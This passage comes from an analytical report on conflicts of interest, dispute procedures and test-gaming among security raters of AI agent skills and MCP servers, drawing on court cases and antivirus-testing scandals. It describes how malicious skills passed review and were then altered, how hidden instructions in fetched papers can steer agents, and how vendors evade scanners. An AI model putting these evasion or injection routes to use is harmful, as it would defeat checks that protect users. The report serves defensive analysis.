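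A marketplace can also make developers pay an outside laboratory to assess their apps. Since 2019, Google has required this of developers whose apps read people's Gmail messages and send the data to the developers' own servers. They must hire a Google-approved assessor and repeat the assessment regularly. Google at first expected an assessment to cost $15,000 to $75,000 or more. The App Defense Alliance, which Google founded in 2019 with ESET and two other security companies, has since published standard tests for such assessments, with cheaper levels for less risky apps. Developers of ordinary Android apps can volunteer for an assessment and show the result in Google's store.

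The developer still pays the laboratory, as under Common Criteria, but has less control. Google decides which apps need an assessment and which laboratories may do it, and every app at a given level takes the same test. Google can also stop accepting a lenient laboratory's reports, which makes K large for a laboratory that gets much of its work from these assessments.

The requirement changed who could afford to offer some products. A company with a million paying users could easily absorb $15,000, but for the author of a free app with 1,000 users, that is $15 per user. It is harder to know whether the assessed apps became safer, because developers who couldn't pay may have dropped out, and those who stayed may already have been more careful. An extension marketplace that copied the scheme would probably have to limit it to extensions with dangerous access, such as those that can read all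 of a user's email, and use cheaper checks for the rest.

### Who pays the companies that scan extensions

Most extension marketplaces use scanners from companies that also sell other products. Socket and Snyk, for example, sell to the same developers who read their audits on skills.sh, and Cisco and NVIDIA sell products to companies that build and run AI agents.

Vercel calls Gen, Socket and Snyk its "partners" and their reports "independent". When it announced the audits, it didn't disclose whether any of them pays it or is paid by it, so readers can't tell from the word "partner" which bias to expect. If Vercel pays the auditors, they have a reason not to annoy it by failing too many popular skills. If they pay Vercel, or work free in exchange for publicity, the audits are partly advertising, and an auditor gains from finding dangers that its other products can fix.

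Anthropic has been more open about its directory of connectors, which link its Claude models to outside services through MCP servers. It says that listing is free and "not pay-to-play", that everyone goes through the same review and that nobody can get a faster one. It negotiates different terms only with a few strategic partners. If Anthropic keeps to these rules, it earns no fee for approving a bad connector, though it still benefits from a larger directory.

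Anthropic limits what it stands to lose. It says it reviews submissions to its directories initially and on an ongoing basis, but under the directory terms it is "not obligated to monitor" the software, and developers must cover claims against Anthropic arising from their software. OpenClaw likewise calls ClawHub's audits "strong safety signals" but not a guarantee. Such terms are common, and no marketplace could promise perfect safety, but they make K mainly a loss of reputation. A marketplace loses little reputation when users never trace a theft to an extension.

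### Whether security companies exaggerate

PointGuard AI sells a gateway that controls which MCP servers a company's agents may use. It reports in *We Tested 36,500 Public MCP Servers* that it graded 36,527 servers from A to F and gave 67% of them a D or an F. It says these servers "carry serious security flaws", then recommends its gateway for blocking servers with low grades.

The grades don't support that claim. Half of a server's score depends on its security, including known vulnerabilities and exposed passwords. Another 30% depends on how well its developer maintains and documents it, and 20% on its popularity. Two hypothetical servers show what can happen:

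| | Security (50%) | Operations (30%) | Popularity (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New server from an unknown developer | 80 | 40 | 5 | 53 |
| Popular server with weaker security | 60 | 90 | 100 | 77 |

The more secure server gets the lower score. PointGuard AI didn't publish the cut-offs for each letter with these results, but on an ordinary school scale, the first server would get an F and the second a C. PointGuard AI itself writes that "popularity is not proof of safety". Popularity may help in deciding which risks to deal with first, but it doesn't belong in a grade that companies will read as a safety rating.

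PointGuard AI also says that a D or an F directly signals exposure to poisoned tool descriptions, but the criteria it lists cover the server's code, maintenance and popularity, and don't mention the descriptions. It also warns that agents using public servers will most likely connect to unsafe code. That would follow if agents picked servers at random, but many public projects are abandoned experiments that few people use.

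These grades may become more influential, because PointGuard AI is working with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, to publish risk ratings for AI models and MCP servers. The alliance already has a public ratings database called RiskRubric. PointGuard AI says the aim is to replace any single vendor's opinion with an open standard. A neutral publisher could help achieve this if it controlled the criteria and let others repeat the tests. If it only put its name on PointGuard AI's scores, the ratings would look more independent without being so. PointGuard AI's announcement of the results does not disclose any payment between the company and the alliance.

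How often a company flags extensions probably depends more on what its scanner looks for than on its commercial interest. Gen and Socket both sell security products, but Gen failed skills on skills.sh more than three times as often as Socket did. NVIDIA profits when people run more agents, which might tempt it to be lenient, yet its scanner flagged nearly half of ClawHub. Exaggeration is easier to see in the case of PointGuard AI, which presented a mixed score as a finding about security flaws and then offered a product to deal with them.

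### Whether raters favour partners and their own products

Socket publishes a skill called socket-scan that checks a software project for dangerous packages. In March 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub, which audits skills on skills.sh alongside Socket, rated it "SAFE". Gen's report, *socket-scan* (2026), lists five kinds of risk. The skill downloads and runs code from the internet, executes commands, contains a working demo token, can upload a list of the project's components to Socket, and reads files in which an attacker might have hidden instructions.

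An auditor could reasonably pass a skill like this, because a tool that scans software needs most of these abilities and the uploads are documented. Snyk and Gen have also each given a poor rating to a skill that uses another auditor's tool, so these three ratings don't suggest that the auditors have agreed to rate each other's tools leniently.

Three ratings can't rule out a weaker bias either, and even a larger sample might not. If Gen fails 13.8% of all skills, it would pass 20 ordinary skills in a row about 5% of the time (0.862²⁰). A perfect record for 20 partner skills would be only modest evidence of favouritism, especially since established security companies probably write safer skills than average. A better test would submit copies of the same skill under a partner's name and an unknown one. If the verdicts differed, that would show that the name affects them, although a known vendor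 might deserve some extra trust.

Auditors would be most tempted to be lenient with Vercel's own products. Vercel decides which companies audit skills.sh, and the site's combined audit page includes several collections of skills from Vercel Labs. An auditor that gave one of these a failing rating would embarrass the company that displays its ratings.

The arrangement also allows auditors to rate their own skills. Vercel described audits by all three companies without mentioning any exception for an auditor's own skills, so Socket may be rating its own skill, socket-scan. Users can discount that verdict if they can see who gave it and compare it with the other two. They couldn't do so if the marketplace combined all three into a single badge.

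OpenClaw has rated ClawHub skills written by people connected with OpenClaw. For example, ClawScan flagged the Roku controller even though an OpenClaw maintainer had written it. This is reassuring, but the example comes from OpenClaw itself.

### Protection as a paid feature

Some companies sell safety checks. The software company JFrog, for example, offers a scanner for agent skills only to customers with its AI Catalog Security bundle, according to JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills*. They use it to check skills before their developers and agents get them, so they are paying JFrog to check other people's products. The conflict of interest is greater when a company charges more for protection against extensions to its own product.

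Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes a scan that is available only on the company's Enterprise plans, at no extra cost. When someone uploads or edits a third-party skill or plugin, Claude examines it, usually within two minutes, and returns a pass, a warning or a fail. A failed skill can't run unless someone in the organisation with the right permission allows that version.

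Even for Enterprise customers, the scan doesn't cover MCP servers, skills added before the customer switched it on, or skills that users create with Claude. It also isn't available to organisations that manage their own encryption keys, require Anthropic to retain no data, or use its settings for American health-privacy law. These organisations often have the most sensitive data. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* adds that skills uploaded through its API aren't scanned, and advises customers to use a review checklist as well.

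Smaller companies have to go without the scan. Novaknown points out in *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) that Anthropic sells its Team plan to groups of 2 to 150 people, while Enterprise has a minimum of 20 seats, so a company of ten would have to pay for twice as many seats as it has people. Novaknown contrasts this with Microsoft, which scans every extension in the marketplace for its code editor VS Code at no charge to users.

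Novaknown overstates the difference somewhat by writing that everyone outside Enterprise has to read the code themselves, since Anthropic reviews software submitted to its directories regardless of the user's plan. The scan matters most for skills that employees find elsewhere and upload. But a company with ten employees is less likely than a large one to have anyone who can judge those skills.

Charging for the scan gives Anthropic a reason to make it good, since large customers can leave if it fails them. But Anthropic would lose a selling point for its most expensive plan if every customer got the same protection. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to extending the scan to everyone, at least for popular skills. Anthropic stores its verdicts, so repeat uploads of a skill get a result almost at once, and showing a stored "fail" to a small team would cost very little. Until Anthropic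 shows small teams these verdicts, an attacker can avoid the scan by aiming a malicious skill at companies with fewer than 20 employees.

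## How disputes between raters and vendors are settled

Scanners flag many harmless skills, and a flag can keep a skill out of a marketplace or stop it from running inside a company. A vendor who objects might argue that the finding is wrong, that the method is unfair, or that the rater is a competitor with something to gain.

| Complaint | What a fair process has to decide | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
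| The finding is wrong | Is the rater's claim true of the exact version it tested? | The files, the rule that produced the flag, a repeat of the test |
| The method is unfair | Does the test measure what the rating claims, for every product in the category? | The test plan, the settings, results for similar products |
| The rater is a competitor | Would the rater give the same verdict to a product it doesn't compete with? | The same test on comparable products, judged by someone with no stake |

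A rater can correct a wrong finding for one vendor, but if a rule is unfair, the rater should change it for everyone, including vendors who never complained. A vendor that shows the rater is a competitor still hasn't shown that the verdict is false.

### What protects an honest mistake

Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, once wrote that the sound of instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued for product disparagement, or harming a product's reputation with false statements. The trial judge found that the sound wandered only "along the wall" between the speakers. The reviewer claimed to have meant exactly that, but the judge didn't believe it and ruled for Bose.

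Consumers Union won on appeal in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984). The U.S. Supreme Court majority held that proving a statement false does not prove "actual malice", which means knowing the statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true. The reviewer had chosen the wrong words and later tried to defend them, but this didn't show that the reviewer knew they were wrong when the article came out. The Court also required appeal judges to examine the evidence of actual malice independently, which gives a tester who loses at trial a real second chance.

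This protection is not certain. Bose hadn't disputed that it had to prove actual malice, so the Court never decided whether every vendor suing for disparagement must do so. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American group that defends journalists, notes that the appeals court in a later case against Consumers Union also declined to decide the question.

That case concerned the Suzuki Samurai, a small SUV. In 1988 Consumer Reports rated it "not acceptable" and wrote that it "easily rolls over in turns". Sales collapsed, and in 1996 Suzuki sued for $60 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*. Suzuki argued that the testers had changed the course after the Samurai completed the original one without tipping. The dispute was largely about motive, because a tester may have good reasons to make a test harder. *Suzuki vs. Consumers Union*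 (Bewley, 2002) relays Suzuki's announcement that an appeals court had found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether Consumers Union had knowingly published falsehoods for financial reasons.

Suzuki and Consumers Union settled in July 2004, eight years after Suzuki sued and before any jury decided the case. Consumers Union paid nothing and retracted nothing, but agreed to a "clarification" that readers might have misunderstood the word "easily", which referred to severe turns, not routine driving. The Auto Channel's *Suzuki and Consumers Union Agree to Settle Lawsuit* (2004) reproduces the joint statement, in which Suzuki also recognised Consumers Union's stated commitment to objective testing. Under terms published by LA Car, neither side could use the test or the lawsuit in advertising or fundraising.

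Consumer Reports and Suzuki both told reporters they were pleased with the settlement of their defamation suit. In the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit* (2004), Richard Samp, a lawyer whose organisation had supported Suzuki in court, suggests this is because people who sue for libel often want a public statement that restores their name more than they want money. If he is right, a rater that routinely publishes clarifications could avoid some lawsuits.

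German courts also give testers a lot of freedom over methods and grades, as long as the testing is neutral, competent and aims to be objective. They are stricter about factual claims. In late 2013 the testing foundation Stiftung Warentest gave a Ritter Sport nut chocolate its worst grade, "unsatisfactory". The label promised natural flavouring, but the foundation believed that the flavouring piperonal was synthetic. Ritter Sport denied this, and courts in Munich ruled in its favour in January 2014 and again on appeal that September. The foundation had detected piperonal in the laboratory but only inferred that it was synthetic, and readers would have assumed that the laboratory had established this too.

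Ritter Sport wanted an order to stop Stiftung Warentest from repeating its claim, and the company did not have to show that the foundation had lied. Good faith is a much weaker defence against such an order than against a demand for damages, so an honest tester can still have to withdraw a rating.

A scanner can easily make the same mistake as Stiftung Warentest. If it detects that a skill reads a password and connects to the internet, and then reports "data theft", it has added a guess about where the password goes and why. It would be safer and more informative for the rater to publish what the scanner detected and label the guess as a guess.

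### When the rater is a competitor

Enigma Software and Malwarebytes both sell programs that find and remove malware. In October 2016, Malwarebytes' program began labelling Enigma's products as threats and "potentially unwanted programs", and blocking or quarantining them. Enigma sued, alleging that Malwarebytes was retaliating for Enigma's earlier lawsuit against Bleeping Computer, a website that had criticised Enigma's software and, according to Enigma, earned commissions from Malwarebytes.

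Malwarebytes first relied on Section 230, an American law that protects companies when they filter material they consider objectionable. A district court dismissed the case on that basis in 2017. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Malwarebytes Wins Legal Tussle Against Alleged PUP-Maker*, the company's co-founder called this a critical win for all security providers. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, reversed the dismissal and held that the protection doesn't cover filtering "driven by anticompetitive animus".

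The district court then dismissed the case again, this time because it considered the labels opinions. The Ninth Circuit reversed most of that decision in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023). The majority held that when a security company calls a competitor's program "malicious" or a "threat", users will reasonably understand this to mean that the program is malware, which evidence can prove or disprove. But it found "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be a factual claim. One judge dissented, arguing that there is no clear line between harmful and harmless software, and that security companies would now risk liability whenever a court disagreed with their classification.

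In June 2024, the district court let the case proceed. False-advertising law covers only commercial promotion, and Malwarebytes argued that a scan result is part of a product, not an advertisement for it. But Enigma alleged that the labels appeared during a free trial, next to a button marked "Upgrade Now", and the judge accepted that this could make them advertising. Tushnet (2024), in *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*, calls this an edge case but sees some logic in it, because the paid upgrade removes programs rather than providing more information about them.

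None of these rulings decided whether Enigma's software deserved the labels. The German laboratory AV-TEST certified version 5.23 of Enigma's SpyHunter in October 2026, but the lawsuit concerns version 4, so the certificate is weak evidence of who was right in 2016.

The law professor Eric Goldman predicts that most security companies will never again flag a competitor's product, even when it deserves a flag. He also points out in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* that a vendor who doesn't compete with the rater may have no right to sue for false advertising. The ruling therefore matters more for skills published by the raters themselves than for the typical skill, whose developer doesn't sell security software. The auditors on skills.sh, for example, sell competing products, and some might now prefer to stay silent about each other's skills.

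The 2023 ruling also gives raters a reason to choose vague words. Under its reasoning, ClawHub's label "Malicious" looks like a factual claim, while "Review" is closer to "potentially unwanted". A cautious lawyer might recommend "Review" for everything, which would make the label useless. A specific statement, such as "this skill sends your browser passwords to an unknown server", is also a factual claim, but if true, it is much easier to defend than "Malicious".

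### Testing without the vendor's consent

NSS Labs, a Texas company that tested security products, sold private tests to vendors and also ran public comparisons that were free for them. In 2016 CrowdStrike hired it to privately test Falcon, a program that protects computers from attacks. CrowdStrike was unhappy with the quality of the tests, complaining that they counted harmless programs such as Skype as malicious, and ended the arrangement. NSS Labs then obtained Falcon through another company and included it in a public comparison anyway.

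CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on 10 February 2017, four days before the conference where NSS Labs planned to present the results. CrowdStrike asked the court to block publication, arguing among other things that its standard terms prohibited "competitive analysis" of its products.

In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block publication of the test results because nothing showed that NSS Labs had used confidential information from the private test. In the public test, NSS Labs had attacked Falcon from the outside and recorded what it stopped, so the results revealed no trade secrets. The judge added that a tester could hardly stay in business if any vendor that disliked its methods could block publication, and that CrowdStrike could rebut the results in public. The judge also cited a 2016 law that voids standard contract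 terms banning customers from reviewing products, as a sign of how much the public benefits from such information.

CrowdStrike's Falcon scored 74.17%, according to SecurityWeek, while three younger competitors scored above 99%. NSS Labs ranked Falcon 12th of 13 products and gave it a "caution" rating, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike’s Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*. The full comparison cost $2,500. NSS Labs admitted at the time that it hadn't completed the Falcon test and that finishing it might have changed the rating.

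NSS Labs took more than two years to withdraw the results. In May 2019, as part of a confidential settlement, it stated that the test was incomplete and that Falcon had not been "properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) also quotes its apology. A company may sign such a statement partly to end an expensive lawsuit, but the admission about the settings is specific and matches what NSS Labs had conceded in 2017. The judge had described the results as "likely true", which shows that a court can learn little about a technical test in a few days.

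The judge was probably still right not to block publication. If vendors could veto tests, users would see only flattering ones. But a tester working without the vendor's help can easily get the settings wrong. NSS Labs could have reduced this risk by sending CrowdStrike its settings in advance, giving it a week to object, and then deciding for itself whether to change them. It should also have either finished the test or left Falcon out of the ranking.

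Meanwhile, in September 2018, NSS Labs had sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry group that had adopted a testing standard. NSS Labs claimed that vendors were using the standard, which was officially voluntary, to boycott testers they disliked. The concern had some basis, since vendors outnumber testers in AMTSO, according to the law firm Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* (2019). A judge dismissed the complaint in August 2019 but allowed NSS Labs to amend it.

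NSS Labs filed an amended complaint, then dropped the case in December. In its announcement, NSS Labs (2019) credited AMTSO with becoming "more fair and balanced". Symantec's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini note that NSS Labs withdrew a day before it had to answer the other side's latest arguments.

NSS Labs closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic. Former employees told SearchSecurity (*NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil*, 2020) that it had been running out of money long before, and some thought the antitrust case had been expensive and unlikely to succeed. Nobody outside the company knows how much of its decline came from litigation, reputational damage or weak demand.

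### Appeals that don't need a court

A good appeal procedure starts before publication. Stiftung Warentest sends each vendor the measurements for its own product in advance, but not the grades. The vendor can then report errors, such as a test of the wrong model, before it has a grade to bargain over.

A rater of extensions should be more careful about showing vendors its findings before publication, because an attacker who learns that a warning is coming can delete the evidence, rename the skill or steal as much as possible before the warning appears. Previews make sense for disputes over excessive permissions or poor documentation, but the rater should keep a copy of the files it tested. If it suspects theft, it should warn users at once and hear the vendor afterwards.

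The rater can publish the vendor's reply next to the rating. This takes almost no effort and lets users see whether the vendor disputes the facts or only their importance. If the vendor disputes the facts, someone who did not make the original decision should repeat the test on the same files. A clean result for a new version doesn't show that the earlier warning was wrong, since the vendor may have fixed the problem.

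Consumer Reports withdrew its mistaken child-seat results within two weeks, while the Falcon results stood for 27 months. A correction should appear wherever the rating appeared, which for extensions means the marketplace page, the installer and any service that copied the rating.

A scanner blocked the skill clawcall for sending its access key to the service that had issued the key. To dispute the verdict, the developer could point to the line that sends the key. A reviewer would check that the address belongs to the issuer, reverse the verdict and publish the reason. The rater would then look for other skills that the same rule had flagged for the same reason. This last step matters most because it uses one developer's complaint to improve the test.

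### How Apple, Google and EU law handle appeals

Developers can appeal to Apple's App Review Board if Apple rejects or removes their app. Since 2020, they have also been able to challenge a guideline itself, so Apple separates complaints about a finding from complaints about the method. Apple also no longer delays bug fixes for apps already in the store over guideline violations, unless the violations involve legal or safety issues.

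Apple's transparency report for 2022, its first, gives numbers for removed apps:

| Apple's App Store, 2022 | Number |
|---|---|
| Apps removed | 186,195 |
| Removals appealed | 18,412 |
| Apps restored after an appeal | 616 |

Apple restored about 3% of the apps whose developers appealed. This could mean that nearly all the removals were correct, or that Apple rarely admits mistakes. These numbers aren't enough to tell which, because Apple judges the appeals itself. They also don't show that only 3% of all removals were wrong, since nine in ten developers didn't appeal. Some had probably abandoned their apps, and others may have thought an appeal was hopeless.

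Google also lets developers appeal through the console they use to publish apps, and restores an app if it finds that it made an error. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires both companies to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse there.

The Act also requires companies that host other people's content to give developers a reason when they remove content or make it harder to find because it is illegal or breaks their terms. Larger platforms must let developers complain for free for at least six months after a decision, and a person must be involved in deciding the complaint. A developer who is still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. This costs the developer little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the developer wins, but the body's decision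 isn't binding.

These rules would help some extension developers, but they leave large gaps. Platforms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt from the complaint rules, though not from the duty to give reasons. It is unclear whether a warning label counts as a restriction if the skill stays available and easy to find. A security company that only supplies a verdict to a marketplace doesn't host the skill, so the developer would have to complain to the marketplace.

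### What a flagged developer can do today

ClawHub and skills.sh both publish reasons with their verdicts, which a developer needs before appealing. ClawHub's page for the skill *Security Scanner Triage* explains that the skill's instructions fit its stated purpose and that it requires no extra credentials. On skills.sh, Snyk's *scientific-writing* (2026) gives a medium-risk warning with a date, a rule number and an explanation that the skill has an agent collect papers from public sources, and that those papers might contain hidden instructions. The developer can't really dispute this, because reading papers is the point of the skill. A useful reply would describe how the skill protects the agent from such instructions.

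A developer on ClawHub can also change the skill and upload it again. This works well when the scanner has found a real flaw. When it hasn't, the developer has to rewrite working instructions to pass the scan, and the scanner's faulty rule stays in place for everyone else.

A developer who disputes a rating may not know whom to persuade. On skills.sh, a developer with a bad rating from one auditor has to convince that auditor, not Vercel. VirusTotal refers complaints to the maker of whichever antivirus engine raised the alarm. Developers can run Cisco's scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector themselves to find out what triggers a flag. The auditors on skills.sh don't allow this, so a developer there has to rely on the published explanation when contesting a rating.

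### The Scientific Agent Skills triage

K-Dense, a company that publishes a free library of skills for scientists, has responded publicly to safety flags on its skills. It scans the library itself, using Cisco's scanner according to a K-Dense newsletter (2026), and publishes the raw results and a "triage" document that separates real problems from what it considers false alarms. Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report the numbers in *Scientific Agent Skills*, but they work for K-Dense and are defending their own product.

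| | Scan of 27 July 2026 | Scan of 24 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 154 | 163 |
| Findings | 817 | 988 |
| Critical findings | 33 | 34 |
| K-Dense's triage | Upheld none of the critical findings | Not yet done |

K-Dense's main complaint is about the scanner's method. Of the 34 critical findings in August, 28 come from three rules that flag a skill when it both reads a setting from the user's computer and contacts the internet. Skills that use scientific databases often do both, because they read the user's access key and send it to the database. The scanner detects this behavior correctly, but K-Dense says it shouldn't be treated as theft.

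This kind of disagreement seems to be common. The security site ramimac had AI agents investigate 40 findings, made up of the five skills that each of eight scanners had scored as most dangerous. The agents found none of the skills malicious. In 31 cases the scanner had correctly detected something that had a legitimate purpose, and in nine it had misread harmless content. The scanners ran without language models, which might have dismissed some of these alarms, and the agents could have been wrong too. Still, "false positive" covers two different complaints. A misread file calls for a correction, while a correct but harmless finding calls for a lower severity or a better explanation.

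K-Dense's triage is more believable than a simple denial because K-Dense names the rules it objects to, readers can compare its explanation with the published skills, and K-Dense admits that one finding was genuine. That finding came from a fourth rule, which also concerned data leaving the computer, and K-Dense fixed the problem. Kassis and colleagues don't count that rule among the sources of false alarms, and they don't extend July's verdict to the August findings.

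K-Dense is still judging findings about its own skills. A sceptical reader could start with the 11 skills that have critical findings. Eight declare in their headers that they use an access key or something similar, which supports K-Dense's explanation. The other three may also be harmless but deserve a closer look. For each skill, the reader would need to check whether the key goes only to the service that issued it. An independent reviewer could probably check all 11 in a day.

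Raw counts can spread much further than the explanation of them. GearScope's *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), published on a small review site in May 2026, gave the library three out of five and cited 68 critical findings and 107 of 138 skills failing safety checks. By August, only 16 of 163 skills failed the scan. Changes to the skills, the scanner or its language model could all have contributed to the fall, so it doesn't prove that the library was unsafe in May or that it became safer. K-Dense can't make other sites update their pages when it corrects its own.

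### Frightened raters and powerless developers

Lawsuits can silence accurate critics as well as careless ones. Bleeping Computer settled a lawsuit with Enigma and, according to a notice quoted by Ask Leo!, removed a contributor's posts under the agreement. The settlement doesn't show that the posts were false, but readers can no longer judge them.

Suppose a rater finds a serious flaw in a large company's extension. Publishing the warning would earn the rater $2,000 in new subscriptions. There is a 1% chance that the company sues, and a defence would cost $1 million, so the expected legal cost is $10,000. A rater that cares only about money stays silent, even if it is certain to win the case. If the same flaw appears in an extension by a student who can't afford a lawyer, the expected legal cost is close to zero and the rater publishes. Legal risk therefore makes raters more lenient towards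 rich vendors.

For a small developer, such as a student, the rater's own appeal procedure is usually the only remedy. Suzuki spent eight years on its lawsuit, and after a similar period Enigma had only won the right to continue its case. Even a quick victory would cost far more than most free skills will ever earn.

Appeals cost much less than lawsuits. In the earlier example of a marketplace with 10,000 extensions, the scanner flagged 1,942, of which 1,881 were flagged wrongly. If developers appealed half of the wrong flags and all 61 of the correct ones, there would be about 1,000 appeals. At half an hour each and $50 an hour, deciding them would cost about $25,000, or $2.50 per extension in the marketplace.

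Attackers would appeal too. If reviewers wrongly accepted 5% of their appeals, about three of the 61 bad extensions would lose their flags, while up to 940 harmless ones would lose flags they didn't deserve. That would be worthwhile if the flags concern excessive permissions, but perhaps not if the three extensions steal passwords. A marketplace could keep a flag for suspected theft in place until two reviewers agree to lift it.

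## How vendors pass a test without being safe

Vendors appeal against flags they think they don't deserve, but no vendor appeals against an undeserved pass. Some undeserved passes come from gaming, which means changing what the rater sees or measures so as to pass without becoming safer. Gaming depends on a gap between what the rater tests and what users run, and a vendor can create or exploit that gap in four ways:

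| Route | What the rater tests | What users run |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a different version | A specially prepared copy | The ordinary product |
| Changing the product after approval | The product as it was | The product as it is now |
| Narrowing the scope | The parts inside the boundary | The whole product |
| Tuning to a known test | The product under test conditions | The same product in daily use |

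### Submitting a different version

In 2015, three test laboratories (AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin) found that the Chinese antivirus company Qihoo 360 had been earning certificates with settings that most of its customers didn't have. Its product contained several detection engines, including one from Bitdefender and one of Qihoo's own. According to the laboratories' joint statement, quoted by the security writer Cluley in *Revealed*, every copy that Qihoo submitted had Bitdefender's engine switched on and Qihoo's own switched off. As far as the laboratories could tell, customers in Qihoo's main markets got the reverse, which would give them considerably less protection and probably more false alarms. Customers could change the settings, but most people never do.

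The laboratories revoked all the certificates they had given Qihoo that year. Qihoo denied manipulating the tests and cut ties with all three laboratories. According to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*, Qihoo said it had clearly declared the configuration and had used the other engine "to satisfy lab conditions". The laboratories said Qihoo confirmed the difference only after several requests. Even a prompt declaration wouldn't have helped users who saw Qihoo's high score and assumed it applied to the copy on their own computer.

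A vendor can pass a test by submitting a copy of its product that differs from the one its users get, which antivirus testers call a "golden sample". AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires vendors that formally take part in a test to disclose any material difference between the tested product and the one typical users get, apart from routine updates.

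A rater can avoid relying on disclosure by getting its own copy from the public channel. It has to choose the source carefully, because Qihoo had also posted versions with the test settings on what the laboratories called "ostensibly public" parts of its websites. To get the version customers used, the laboratories would have had to download the product the same way an ordinary customer in one of its main markets did.

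A rater can easily check that the extension files it tests are the ones users get. It can install the extension through several ordinary accounts, compare the digital fingerprints of the copies, and publish the fingerprint with the rating. The installer can then show the rating only for files that match.

Someone also has to keep the old files so that others can check the rating later. While Xiong and Zhang were studying ClawHub, the public archive of its skills became inaccessible, and they had to rely on a copy they had made in March. They suggest that marketplaces show which version was reviewed, when, and whether a person or a program reviewed it. None of this works for an MCP server that runs on the vendor's own computers, because outsiders never receive the software and so can't take a fingerprint of it.

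### Changing the product after approval

The copied skills behind the 1.7 million installs reported in August 2026 were harmless when they first appeared on skills.sh, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. Most imitated skills from Paperclip, a popular AI tool.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies Paperclip's code into a look-alike GitHub project |
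| 5 July | skills.sh first shows installs of the copied skills, which still match the originals |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the project |
| 11 July | The attacker makes the skills themselves malicious, and they reach number 8 on the site's trending list |
| 1 August | Zenity Labs notices them |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove them, within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report |

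The skills kept their names and install counts when their contents changed. On 11 July, the trending list showed about 46,600 installs for six of them, so most of the 1.7 million installs probably came after the change. The total adds up installs of several related skills and doesn't count unique users, so the number of victims is unknown.

The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills stayed up for 22 days, which suggests far fewer people were checking new versions of skills than new Python packages.

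A change can also come from someone other than the vendor. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) describes a malicious build of Nx Console, a VS Code extension with about 2.2 million installs. GitHub named the build as the source of an intrusion into its own systems. The extension had a verified-publisher badge, which gives users some information about who publishes an extension but none about what the next build contains.

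If each rating applied only to one fingerprint, the copied skills would have lost their ratings on 11 July, even if no scanner had recognised the new instructions as malicious. But honest vendors would also lose their ratings whenever they released an update. A skill that changes once a week and takes a day to recheck would be unrated for a seventh of the time, including just after an urgent security fix.

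Rescans can detect problems that a fingerprint doesn't reveal, such as a change on a web page that the skill reads. If a marketplace rescans every seven days and recognises the problem the first time, a malicious change stays up for 3.5 days on average. At an assumed five cents per scan, rescanning the 67,453 skills in ClawHub's May snapshot would cost about $3,400 each time, or about $175,000 a year for weekly scans and $1.2 million for daily ones.

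Unstable verdicts may be a bigger drawback of frequent rescans. Repeat scans by Yang and colleagues showed that a scanner can change its verdict on identical files, so a vendor who had changed nothing could lose a pass by chance. The rater could reduce this risk by repeating the scan before changing a verdict on unchanged files.

An expiry date limits how long a rating can mislead people if nobody rescans the extension. It mainly hurts vendors of small, finished tools who have moved on to other work. A rater could therefore base the date on the damage an extension could do, for example 30 days for one that reads passwords and a year for one that formats text.

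### Drawing the scope around the weak parts

Between 6 and 11 July, a rater could have correctly passed the copied Paperclip skills because the skill files were clean. The malicious code was elsewhere in the same project and could have harmed someone who ran the project's software. Zenity Labs doesn't report whether any rater scanned the skills during those five days, or whether the attacker planned the order of events with scanners in mind.

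Vendors can often influence what a test covers, as they can under Common Criteria. The vendor of a skill can do this by choosing what to put in the skill's folder and what to keep on a server.

The rater can fix this by setting the boundary of what it checks and printing it next to the verdict, for example "skill files checked; linked project and servers not checked". Printing the boundary takes almost no effort, but widening it takes a lot, because the rater has to read more code, some of which may be on servers it can't inspect. Checking more can also make the rater too trusting, because an attacker can surround a malicious skill with a reassuring project.

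A stricter rater could give its best rating only to extensions that contain all their instructions, but that would rule out many useful ones. A skill that reports exchange rates has to fetch them, and an agent may treat fetched text as instructions. The rater could allow such a skill to contact a fixed list of addresses and say on the badge that the rating doesn't cover what those addresses send back.

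### Tuning the product to a known test

Volkswagen passed American emissions tests with the same diesel cars it sold to the public. The cars' software recognised a test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. These inputs "precisely track" the federal test procedure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of affected cars in the United States at about 590,000.

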